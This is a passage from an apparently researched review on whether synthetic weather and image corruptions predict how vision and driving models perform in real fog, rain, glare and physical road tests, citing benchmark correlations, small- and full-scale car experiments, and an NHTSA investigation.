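Scores on images with altered blur or brightness correlated moderately with performance under some of the real changes, and scores on JPEG-compressed images correlated very strongly with consistency between neighbouring frames, but no effect correlated well with all the real changes. The negative correlation for fog probably comes from the models trained to resist malicious changes, which are unusually consistent from frame to frame but less robust to effects such as reduced contrast.

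Individual models can improve on one kind of robustness without improving on the other. A standard ResNet-50 got 41.6 percent of corrupted images right. One trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two techniques based on distorted images, got 58.3 percent, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was still about zero. The model with the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 2.1 points, was a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 kinds of object instead of the usual 1,000. It got 47.3 percent of corrupted images right, slightly fewer than an ordinary ResNet-152.

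Even the stronger correlations don't show that learning to handle blur or brightness would help on real photographs. Models the team trained on those effects gained no substantial effective robustness on the real test sets.

Details unrelated to weather or lighting, such as how the images are stored, can also have a large effect on the correlation. The brightness row comes from the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEG-compressed. When the team generated the same effect in memory without saving the images, the correlation with ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11. The two versions used different code, so compression may not be the only cause.

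The low correlations are limited evidence for two reasons. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness ranged only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points, and some of that variation was chance, so there was little to predict. More importantly, none of the seven test sets isolates bad weather. The table is good evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of general robustness, but it doesn't show whether accuracy in artificial fog predicts accuracy in real fog.

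Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). They introduced DeepAugment and ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and found that training with DeepAugment helped on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues confirmed this in a later version of their paper, where DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. So the same training can look very effective or useless, depending on the real test set.

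Scores also seem to predict real accuracy better when the artificial effect closely matches the real one. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, cite earlier work in which robustness to artificial blur strongly predicted robustness to real blur. Blur is a favourable case because a simple filter reproduces much of the effect of a badly focused lens.

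A varied set of crude effects might predict accuracy on real photographs well enough, even if none of the effects looks realistic. A separate question is whether more realistic effects would predict it better.

### Does variety make up for poor realism?

Laugros and colleagues took 40 corruptions and measured, for each pair, how much training a model on one made it more robust to the other. They used these scores to sort the corruptions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. Across 21 models, robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when they were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different ones. A benchmark with many similar corruptions therefore largely repeats the same measurement.

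The team then built thousands of random benchmarks and correlated models' accuracy drops on them with their drops on five other test sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches. Benchmarks of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.716 when they came from all six. With three corruptions from each of the six categories, the average was 0.748. ImageNet-C's average was 0.702. For benchmarks of 12 corruptions, drawing unevenly from the six categories lowered the average from 0.740 to as little as 0.680.

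These are averages over test sets that include sketches and artworks. On the three sets of photographs, the 18-corruption benchmarks averaged 0.770 and ImageNet-C averaged 0.769. The 18-corruption benchmarks predicted accuracy on ImageNet-A better than ImageNet-C did, but predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 worse, so their overall advantage came from the sets of sketches and artworks.

The correlations are also much higher than Taori and colleagues', probably in part because the study compared drops in accuracy without subtracting an expected drop. Laugros and colleagues say the models they compared had similar accuracies, but the models range from ResNet-18 to a large model pretrained on Instagram pictures, for which Taori and colleagues list standard accuracies of 69.8 and 84.2 percent. More accurate models tend to lose less on both kinds of test, which by itself produces a correlation.

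Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, ran a test closer to driving. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and scored them on Cityscapes photographs with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity three. They also scored them on ACDC's real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night. The average score over the 15 corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on ACDC, and the team concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. (*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern from the same design, so it adds little independent support.)

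This study used raw scores too, so general quality accounts for an unknown part of the correlation. That matters less to someone who only wants to choose the best model for bad weather and doesn't care why it is best. For that purpose, a correlation *r* translates into the chance that two randomly chosen models come in the same order on both tests. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the chance is

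$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The average can narrow down a long list of models, but it would put nearly a quarter of pairs in the wrong order. By the same formula, the improvement that Laugros and colleagues found, from 0.702 to 0.748, raises the chance of ordering a pair correctly from 75 to 77 percent.

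None of this evidence shows how often a model will fail on real photographs. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower on the artificial images than on the real ones, the correlation would be perfect, but every estimate of real accuracy would be 20 points too low. The scores also come from still photographs, so they don't show whether a model's score predicts how a vehicle drives.

### Does a more realistic effect predict better?

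In Agnihotri and colleagues' results, transformations that look more realistic don't consistently predict real-world performance better. Artificial snow had the highest correlation with its real counterpart, although the team notes that it looks different to people. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

Chance could explain much of the gap between frost and fog. The paper lists 26 model designs for Cityscapes, and with that many, the 95 percent range is about zero to 0.65 for the fog correlation and about 0.40 to 0.84 for frost. Still, we would expect a low correlation for fog because the simulated effect doesn't vary with distance, and models that cope with an even haze may differ in how well they find distant objects. The low correlation for night is even less surprising, because the brightness corruption doesn't simulate darkness.

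A direct test of realism needs several versions of the same weather on the same photographs. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test for rain. It introduces CascadeRS, which uses depth and segmentation maps to add reflections, puddles, fog and ten layers of streaks, in that order, and compares it with three earlier methods. PBR is an early version of the physics-based rain that Tremblay and colleagues tested, Cityscapes-Rain adds streaks and fog, and TPSeNCE is a GAN.

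In the survey, 77 participants ranked sets of four pictures that showed the same scene with each method's rain. The team then ran the segmentation models SegFormer, FastSeg and GCNet on each kind of artificial rain and on ACDC's real rain.

| Method | Realism score from people | FID to real ACDC rain (lower is closer) | Segmentation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBR | 1,131 | 200.7 | Well below those in real rain |
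| Cityscapes-Rain | 1,604 | 150.8 | Close to clear weather |
| TPSeNCE | 1,718 | 111.9 | Close to clear weather |
| CascadeRS | 2,015 | 123.3 | Similar to real rain for SegFormer, stronger drops for the other two |

The least convincing rain was harder for the models than real rain and would have raised false alarms, while the two methods in the middle were too easy and would have given false confidence. The most convincing rain came closest to matching the difficulty of real rain, but only for one of the three models. Choosing a method by FID would have led to the wrong one, since TPSeNCE's images were closest to the real ones by that measure but barely lowered the models' scores.

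The results also suggest that reflections, which simple overlays leave out, are the part of rain that matters most. When Tijink and colleagues added the effects one at a time, reflections lowered segmentation scores much more than streaks alone, and puddles lowered them slightly further.

The match with real rain is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, CascadeRS has ten levels of intensity, and a tester can bring an average score closer to almost any target by changing the mix of levels. Second, the target score reflects differences other than rain. A SegFormer model trained on Cityscapes had an overlap score of 0.68 on clear Cityscapes photographs and 0.43 on ACDC rain photographs, but the ACDC photographs were also taken in other places with another camera. Artificial rain that lowers Cityscapes scores to the ACDC level could therefore be harsher than real rain. ACDC's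 clear photographs would be a better starting point, because adding rain to them would leave the place and camera unchanged.

### Benchmarks made by image generators

In some recent benchmarks, an image generator produces the whole picture, including the object, so there is no original photograph to take the label from. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) contains 192,168 generated images of 100 ImageNet classes. They show 14 changes, including snow, rain, fog and several artistic styles, at five severities. For each class and change, the team trained a small set of extra weights for a diffusion model. Multiplying these weights by a larger number gives more snow, for example, while the object stays roughly the same.

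Too much snow can bury the object or turn it into something else. The team therefore built a filter from four similarity checks, two against text descriptions and two against the unchanged image, and rejected an image if it failed at least two. On hand-labelled images, the filter removed 88 percent of those that no longer showed the right class and 12 percent of those that did. An earlier kind of filter, based only on text, removed 90 percent and 36 percent of these groups, respectively. It threw out so many hard but valid images that ResNet-50's accuracy appeared to fall less than it really did, which is the selection bias described in the previous section. With the new filter, the measured drop was close to the drop on the hand-labelled images.

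Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can depend on the severity of the transformation. For the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the models it was compared with at low severity and worse at high severity. Agnihotri and colleagues used a single severity, so their correlations might not hold at others.

CNS-Bench's comparison with real photographs is much smaller. Dünkel and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a dataset with real photographs of objects in rain, snow and fog, and tested it on those photographs and on generated versions. Accuracy on the generated images stayed around 95 percent up to a scale of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, most of all in fog, but it was always higher than on the real photographs. The researchers attribute this to other problems in the real photographs, such as noise and low image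 quality. That is plausible, but those problems will also affect a car's camera in bad weather, so a test that leaves them out will tend to be too easy. Testing a single model also can't show whether the generated images would rank several models correctly.

In *BLEnD-Vis*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made a matched comparison with several models, though on a very different task. Vision-language models are given a picture of, for example, a snack or a sport and must choose which of four regions it belongs to. For 100 of these regional facts, the team assembled three sets of pictures: one from an older Google image generator, one from a newer version, and one of real photographs people had picked from the web.

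| Model | Real photographs | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83% | 63% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 78% | 55% | 76% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68% | 47% | 67% |
| Average | 76.3% | 55.0% | 74.7% |

Accuracy on images from the older generator was 21.3 percentage points lower than on real photographs, and accuracy on images from the newer one was 1.7 points lower. With only 100 questions, a gap of 1.7 points can't be distinguished from no difference. The improvement between generators is far too large to be chance, and it is the clearest evidence among these studies that better images can bring scores closer to those on real photographs. This result may not carry over to images of weather, because a picture of a snack can be recognisable even if the physics of light is wrong. The people choosing the photographs looked for ones that represented each fact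 well, so everyday photographs might be harder.

Scores on the older generator's images still ranked the three models correctly. The images would have been a poor way to estimate accuracy on real photographs, but adequate for choosing the best of these three models, whose scores on real photographs were at least 5 points apart.

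## Do failures found with synthetic images recur under real physical conditions?

Correlations between scores on still images don't measure how well a model drives. A crash in real rain differs from a test on an altered recording in three ways: the camera records real rain, the model's outputs affect its later inputs, and a physical car carries out the commands imperfectly. Most experiments change only one or two of these, so each addresses a different part of the question.

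### The same artificial effects on two cars

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a physical 1:16-scale electric car around an 11-metre indoor track, and a digital copy of it around a simulated version of the track. As each car drove, a program added Hendrycks and Dietterich's artificial corruptions to its camera images. Three steering models each drove one lap with each of 19 corruptions at five severities, for a total of 285 laps in each setting. A lap counted as a failure if the car left the track, even briefly.

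| Effect | Laps per setting | Failures in the simulator | Failures on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 285 | 197 | 206 |

Stocco and colleagues conclude that corruptions cause more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car than in the simulator. The difference in frequency is small, at 72 percent of laps compared with 69 percent, and one model, Epoch, failed slightly less often on the physical car. The difference in severity is clearer. The physical car left the track without recovering on 191 laps, compared with 152 in the simulator.

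The team also tried adversarial patterns, which a program calculates pixel by pixel to make a particular model fail. These caused failures on 32 of 36 simulated laps but only 22 of 36 physical ones, and the model Chauffeur went from eight failures to none. Stocco and colleagues think the natural noise in real camera images disrupts these patterns. Blur and darkening don't depend on exact pixel values, so it makes sense that their failures recurred more consistently in the physical tests.

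The team trained one copy of each model on simulated images and another on real ones, so some of the differences between the two settings may come from the training. The fog was artificial in both settings, so the experiment can't show how either car would perform in real fog.

A result from driving without image corruptions helps explain why tests on single images can mislead. The distributions of steering angles in the simulator and on the physical car were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the track differed for all three models. The physical car followed a less smooth path and corrected its steering more often, possibly because real motors respond with a delay.

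### False alarms and false confidence in simulation

If a simulated test and a real one disagree, either the simulated images or the simulated motion could be responsible. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated the two by running the same obstacle courses in four ways:

- in a full simulation
- with a real small-scale car that moved around an actual room while the driving system received simulated images
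- in mixed reality, where the real car used its own sensors and a program inserted rendered objects into their data
- with a real car and real obstacles

They tested a steering model that used a camera and a separate driving system that used LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and produces a cloud of points. On an easy course, neither system failed in any setting. On a harder course with an obstacle on a bend, and in an unfamiliar room, the results diverged:

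| Test | Simulation | Real car, simulated images | Mixed reality | Real car and obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering model, harder course | 5 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR system, harder course | 0 of 8 failed | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Steering model, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 failed | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On one course the steering model failed only in simulation, and on another it failed only in the physical test. A tester therefore couldn't correct the simulation results by assuming that simulation is always too harsh or always too easy.

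The second column shows that the images caused the false alarms. The simulated car travelled about 30 percent too far for a given throttle setting, and using a real car removed almost all of that error. The steering model still failed every run with the real car because its input images were simulated.

For the LiDAR system, the team bypassed perception and gave the planning software the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then finished all eight runs, so its four earlier failures had come from perception. These failures had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean.

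Mixed reality matched the real results best. It is also the closest of these methods to transforming a photograph, since it changes only part of a real image. On a structural similarity score where 1 means identical, its obstacle images scored 0.93 against real ones, compared with 0.21 for simulated images. A high score was almost guaranteed, because most of each picture came from the real camera. Still, the driving results support altering real images instead of rendering whole scenes, at least for solid obstacles. This advantage may not extend to fog, which changes every pixel.

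The exact match of four failures in eight runs is partly luck. Even if both sets of eight runs had a true failure rate of 50 percent, their counts would match only about 20 percent of the time. The steering model's results on the harder course are more convincing, because a difference between five failures in five runs and none in five is unlikely to be chance. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that their small car, simple tracks and non-photorealistic simulator may have exaggerated the gap.

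### From recordings to a full-size car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) moved this kind of testing to a public street. Their Volkswagen Passat had cameras, LiDAR and enough computing power to alter the sensor data during the drive. The street was 450 metres long, with three bends, parked cars and no lane markings, and the car drove at 20 kilometres an hour.

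The team tested two driving systems. One was a steering model based on DAVE-2, trained on 292,000 images from the same street. The other used LiDAR to find obstacles and separate software to plan a path around them. Of the 72 artificial effects, 31 were for LiDAR and 41 for the camera. The results section gives 42 camera effects, but the total number of runs fits 41. The camera effects came from PerturbationDrive, whose developers had screened an earlier set by eye.

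The experiment had three stages:

1. Apply every effect at every severity to a 128-second recording, and compare the outputs with those for the unaltered recording.
2. Replay recordings on the car's own computers to check that each effect runs fast enough.
3. Add the effects to the live sensor data while the system drives the car.

The second stage excluded some of the most relevant effects. Each camera effect had to run in less than 33 milliseconds per frame, and five were too slow, including fog (288 milliseconds) and rain streaks (40 milliseconds). The team therefore never drove the car with artificial fog or rain streaks in its camera images. For LiDAR, the limit was 0.2 seconds per point cloud, and two physics-based snow effects took more than 20 seconds.

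The team therefore also wrote simpler LiDAR weather effects. These delete points at random, and a point at distance *d* survives with probability

$$P_{\text{surv}}(d) = e^{-\alpha d},$$

where α sets the severity. This is the same exponential as in the fog equation. But the simple version was harsher than the detailed ones. With the simple fog, the system kept 77 percent of its original detections on average, compared with 88 and 95 percent for two physics-based versions. A failure in the live test with this fog might therefore not have occurred with a more detailed simulation.

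For each effect, the live test began at the highest severity and moved to a lower one only after a failure. Of the 36 camera effects that were fast enough for the live test, 15 caused at least one failure. Some, such as dense snowflakes, made the steering swing so wildly that the run couldn't properly start. Others made the car drift off its path on a bend or hit a parked car.

### How well did the recordings predict the driving?

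For the camera system, the mean squared steering error on the recording correlated moderately with the live failure rate. Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.56, with a 95 percent range of 0.46 to 0.64. But when Lambertenghi and colleagues listed the five worst combinations of effect and severity by each measure, the two lists did not overlap.

The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than the correlation. The team made only 119 live runs across both systems, or about one per combination, so each combination's failure rate was either 0 or 100 percent. According to the published results, 36 camera combinations failed. These all tie for the highest failure rate, so any list of the worst five depends on how someone breaks the tie. Even if the five combinations with the highest recorded error were all among those 36, five drawn at random from the 36 would include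 none of them about 45 percent of the time.

For whole effects, a high average error on the recording was a good warning of failures on the street, but a lower error did not rule them out. Among the camera effects fast enough to test live, the six with the highest average error (snowflakes, blending with a second image, false colours, blacked-out patches, sun glare and frost) all caused failures on the street. So did nine of the other 30.

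A filter that removes an image's coarse detail, for example, hardly changed the steering on the recording, yet the car hit something after completing 96 percent of the route. Artificial raindrops produced eight times the average squared error, and the car finished the route at the highest severity. (With one run each, some of these outcomes could be chance.)

Part of the reason is that mean squared error ignores the order of the mistakes. Suppose a car with 2.8 metres between its axles travels at 20 kilometres an hour with its front wheels turned 1 degree too far to the left. If nothing corrects the error, the car will be about 10 centimetres off its path after one second and 87 centimetres off after three. If the error instead alternates between left and right each frame, the car stays close to its path, but the mean squared error is the same. The difference doesn't show up in a recording,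 because every frame comes from a car that is still in the right place.

The relationship was weaker for LiDAR. The share of detections lost on the recording correlated with the failure rate at 0.40. Random thinning of the point cloud left 74 percent of detections and caused no failures, whereas one type of noise left 94 percent and ended a run after a tenth of the route. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles vanish and reappear from one frame to the next. An average over all frames can hide a brief gap just as the car has to steer around something.

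All these live runs added artificial effects to sensor data from an ordinary day. They test whether failures found in recordings recur in a moving car, but can't show whether artificial glare affects a model as real glare does.

### Mud, sun and rain

The same study also tested the steering model in real adverse conditions: wet ground, mud on the windscreen, raindrops on the windscreen, and sun glare. The original model finished all three runs in normal conditions but only one of its 12 runs in adverse conditions, which was on wet ground.

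Three of these conditions have a rough artificial counterpart in the live test:

| Condition | Original model with the artificial effect | Original model in the real condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | Failed at the three highest severities | Failed 3 of 3 runs |
| Mud (artificial "splatter") | Failed at the two highest severities | Failed 3 of 3 runs |
| Raindrops | Finished at the highest severity | Failed 3 of 3 runs |

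The glare and mud failures recurred under real conditions, but the artificial raindrops would have given false confidence about real rain. The program added only drops, not other effects of rain such as a wet road. The comparison is approximate, because the artificial tests used a shorter stretch of the street and nobody matched the severity of the artificial conditions to that of the real ones. The original model was also so fragile that almost any harsh test would have correctly predicted trouble. Agreement between artificial and real tests would be stronger evidence for a model that coped with some real conditions and failed in others.

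Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained a second version of the model on the original training images plus one altered copy of each, made with a random effect at a random severity. This version finished all 12 runs in the adverse conditions. It also drove more smoothly in normal conditions, with an average steering jitter of 0.44, compared with 0.64 for the original model.

The effects were simple and many looked nothing like weather, so the result is good evidence that training images don't have to be realistic to be useful. The experiment doesn't show which effects helped, whether more realistic ones would have helped more, or whether the same images make good tests. The altered copies roughly doubled the training set, and the experiment didn't include a comparison with a model trained on the same number of additional ordinary images.

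The difference between the models is too large for chance alone to explain. But each model had only three runs in each condition. If three of six runs fail and the model makes no difference, all three failures will be the original model's one time in 20. All the runs used the same car on the same street, and both models had trained on that street, although in a different season. The team alternated between the models, which makes it less likely that one had better weather.

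### Rebuilding a rendered scene

In the Volkswagen test, the real and artificial conditions differed in severity, route and day. A more direct method is to physically build the scene shown in a particular synthetic image, photograph it and check whether the model makes the same mistake. The tester then doesn't have to rate the image's realism, measure its distance from other photographs or assume that a correlation across many models applies to the model being tested.

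Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, recreated synthetic test scenes in a real car. They were testing models that describe a car's interior, including whether the driver is wearing a seat belt and which way a baby seat faces. Their tool, ISU-Test, renders scenes from 3D models and searches for ones that the vision language model describes wrongly. They randomly chose 53 scenes from tests that a BMW prototype had passed or failed, and rebuilt them with three volunteers as drivers and a doll as the baby, which took up to six hours. For every photograph, a majority of three annotators judged that it showed the same scene as its rendering.

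The prototype then answered questions about 12 features in both versions of each scene. Its two answers were either both right or both wrong in 89 percent of cases. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that failures in the renderings mostly recur in real scenes.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the 89 percent agreement, because the figure includes all the questions the model answered correctly both times. The 53 scenes and 12 features give 636 pairs of answers, of which about 70 disagree. Suppose the model made 50 mistakes on the renderings and 50 on the photographs. Then 35 mistakes would be only on renderings, 35 only on photographs, and 15 on both, so only 30 percent of the failures found with renderings would have recurred. With 150 mistakes on each side, the share would be 77 percent. To judge whether failures recur, a tester needs to know what share of the failures on renderings also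 occurred on the photographs.

Some disagreement, however, has nothing to do with realism. The prototype was consistent only a little over 90 percent of the time when it received the same image repeatedly. Sorokin and colleagues reduced this inconsistency by running the prototype three times on each image and taking the most common answer.

The disagreements made up only about 2 percent of answers about the driver's expression, gender and phone, but were more common for luggage and seat belts. The front seats partly hid the luggage, and a black belt was hard to see against a black shirt. A test of this prototype could therefore be trustworthy for phones but not for seat belts, even though the same program rendered both.

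Style transfer from a photograph of one rebuilt scene made the renderings look more like photographs and raised agreement slightly, by 2.6 percent. Sorokin and colleagues also tried newer image editors but rejected them because the edits sometimes moved the driver's arms or changed the camera's viewpoint.

This method is easy to use in a car interior, where a person can put a suitcase on a seat in seconds. Fog over a whole street is much harder to recreate. Sprinklers or a fog chamber can imitate the weather, but the tester then also has to check the imitation against real weather. Testers can instead film the same street on clear and foggy days, add synthetic fog to the clear footage to match the measured visibility, and compare the model's failures on the synthetic and real fog.

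### Comparing test failures with crash records

Crash records also provide evidence about real conditions. On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes that happened in poor visibility while Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, was operating. NHTSA's opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covered about 2.4 million vehicles. The software relies on cameras alone, so the case is especially relevant to image tests.

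By March 2026 the investigation included nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's 2026 summary under the same title, conditions such as glare and airborne dust impaired the cameras, and the software didn't detect the problem or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, in which the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

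On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. Chakraborty (2026) reported in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that the investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles. It was still open when NHTSA wrote to Tesla on 2 July 2026, and no recall or closure appears to have followed by early December, so the defect remains an allegation.

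Testers can use a record like this to decide which failures to look for. If artificial glare makes a model lose track of the car in front, the test reproduces a failure that has reportedly happened on the road. The test may be measuring something else if the glare makes the steering swing wildly while the model still tracks every vehicle. The record also suggests testing whether a system detects that its vision has degraded and how long before a collision it warns the driver, which most of the studies above leave out.

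Some remedies can't be tested on finished images. For example, Tesla has said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If the technique works on the sensor's raw signal, glare added to the finished image comes too late for the technique to remove it. Testing it would require raw sensor data or a real bright light.

Nine crashes can't provide a failure rate. NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and a supervising driver who brakes in time prevents a failure from becoming a crash. The July letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks Tesla for the monthly distance driven with the software on, but it doesn't ask for a breakdown by weather, which would be needed to calculate a rate for fog.

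NHTSA also asked in the letter for the maximum distance at which the system detects objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with measures of severity such as visibility range. If those figures became public, a tester could set the fog equation to the same visibility, run the same system on the artificial images and check whether it stops detecting objects at the same distance.

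## Which conclusions can unrealistic test images still support?

Such matched evidence is rare, so testers usually have to interpret failures that nobody has reproduced in real weather. Some researchers dismiss any image that could not occur in use. Others count the failure as a fault if a person can still make out the scene. Still others treat odd images as stress tests or attacks, for which it doesn't matter how often such images occur naturally. The strength of each view depends on whether the tester wants to show a fault, rank models or estimate a failure rate.

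### Images that could not occur

It is right to dismiss unrealistic test images when estimating a model's failure rate, because a condition that never occurs adds nothing to that rate, however badly the model performs in it.

It is too strict for the other two claims. If a detector misses a pedestrian when black zigzags cross their legs, it may rely too heavily on seeing legs, and so might also miss a pedestrian behind a low wall. The zigzag test doesn't prove this, but it gives the tester a reason to try a wall. Poor images can also still rank models correctly. In the *BLEnD-Vis* comparison, pictures from an outdated generator put three models in the right order.

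It is also hard to decide which images could not occur. Ghobari and colleagues note that recent studies define invalid inputs as those under-represented in the training data, but that definition can also exclude real rain. *TestifAI* instead sets a limit on Kernel Inception Distance, a measure of how far altered images are from the originals, and attributes failures on images beyond that limit to the images being invalid. Its developers calculated this distance for all 1,296 combinations of effects in their test. They found recognisable and unrecognisable images at the same distance, and near the limit some images with greater distances were easier to recognise. Adding up the severities of the effects doesn't solve the problem, because bad weather and sensor faults often occur together.

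### Images that people can still read

Hu and colleagues' experiments with human viewers are based on the principle that a model should tolerate any image change that people tolerate. The best argument for this principle is that if a person can still find a pedestrian in the changed image, the image contains enough information to do so. A model's failure to find the pedestrian is then a fault, at least for a team that has adopted this requirement.

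The principle doesn't predict what will happen in real fog, because images that are easier for people aren't always easier for models. Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues, in *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions* (2024), ran 17 methods for removing haze, rain or snow from real photographs, then gave the results to an object detector. Many of the cleaned pictures looked clearer. The detector's average precision rose with only two of the methods, by 0.005 at most, and with one it fell from 0.506 to 0.273. (The detector had not trained on cleaned images, which may explain part of the drop.)

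A tester can still compare two models by the share of readable images each gets wrong. This ranks them by how well they meet the requirement to handle readable images, but the ranking may differ in real weather. The share also doesn't show how often either model will fail in use, because a readable image may still be rare there.

### Stress tests and attacks

A stress test is meant to find the point at which a model fails, so its images can be rarer and harsher than any in normal use. That point is known only on an artificial scale, such as "level four glare", until someone relates the level to a physical measurement.

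How often an image occurs naturally also doesn't matter in security tests, because an attacker chooses the input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that such tests need a realistic threat instead. The researcher should state what the attacker wants, what they know about the model and what they can change, and give at least one convincing example from a real system.

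In one example, a pirate streaming a boxing match has to get past an automated copyright check. Cropping the picture or filming a television screen may work, and viewers will tolerate the result as long as they can follow the fight. Ugly, obviously altered images are therefore the right test for that system.

The best-known example for self-driving cars, an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign, is less convincing. Researchers have often used it to justify work on tiny image changes, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

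Crude changes can also expose weaknesses that subtle ones miss. The best defence at the time for a handwritten-digit classifier resisted small changes to the pixels. It failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also made the classifier fail, after a median of six attempts.

A failure on an unrealistic image is a real security weakness if an attacker can submit any image file to the classifier. An attacker in the street can't edit the pixels from a car's camera and would have to use paint, light or an object. So an image used to test security doesn't have to look natural, but an attacker must be able to produce it.

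The success rate of an attack isn't a failure rate in use, and it doesn't settle which model is better either. Let *q* be the share of inputs that come from attackers. A defence that loses *a* points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains *b* points under attack is worth having, if all errors are equally costly, only when

$$q\,b > (1-q)\,a.$$

In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defence is worth using only if *q* is at least 7.1 percent, because it gained about 13 points under attack for every point it lost otherwise. The same calculation applies to glare. A model that handles glare better but clear weather slightly worse is the better choice only where glare is common enough.

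The paper's main text treats more errors on ordinary images as a security weakness, since an attacker can keep submitting unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Co-author Ian Goodfellow disagreed, arguing that the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

### Does useful training data make good test data?

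Another defence of artificial weather is that training on it helps in real weather, as it did for the Volkswagen's steering model. Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll tested this in *Time to Shine* (2024). They used the image generator Midjourney to make about 18,000 pictures of cars in fog, rain and snow, then selected and labelled 1,538. Some cars were deformed, but the team still labelled those a person could recognise.

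They then gave four detectors extra training on 512 clear photographs plus either 512 more clear photographs or 512 generated pictures of one weather condition. The table shows average precision in each condition, first after training on only clear photographs and then after training that included generated pictures of that condition.

| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.492 → 0.532 | 0.430 → 0.434 | 0.537 → 0.561 |
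| FCOS | 0.410 → 0.421 | 0.356 → 0.355 | 0.419 → 0.420 |
| RetinaNet | 0.383 → 0.410 | 0.336 → 0.336 | 0.396 → 0.419 |
| SSD | 0.224 → 0.237 | 0.208 → 0.204 | 0.248 → 0.258 |

The largest gain was 8.1 percent in relative terms, for Faster R-CNN in fog. Part of the fog test consisted of Cityscapes photographs with artificial fog. But on a smaller set of photographs of more extreme weather, some of them from the photo site Flickr, the same detector improved by 13.9 percent in fog and 8.2 percent in snow.

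Realism helped but wasn't essential. A simple fog overlay on clear photographs raised Faster R-CNN's fog score to 0.513, a gain about half as large as that from Midjourney's pictures. Overlays of snowflakes, streaks and drops made little difference. The original FCOS and RetinaNet detectors scored higher in fog and snow than any version with the extra training, so the generated pictures recovered only part of the performance lost through that training.

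Gupta and colleagues found smaller effects. They trained the detector YOLOv5 on street photographs in ordinary weather, with or without extra images of bad weather, and tested it on real photographs. These are the scores when training also included colour changes, blur and mixing of images:

| Extra training images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.519 | 0.506 | 0.487 | 0.504 |
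| Real bad weather | 0.523 | 0.474 | 0.509 | 0.502 |
| Rule-based effects | 0.515 | 0.507 | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| GAN | 0.508 | 0.495 | 0.488 | 0.497 |
| Style transfer | 0.521 | 0.512 | 0.498 | 0.510 |

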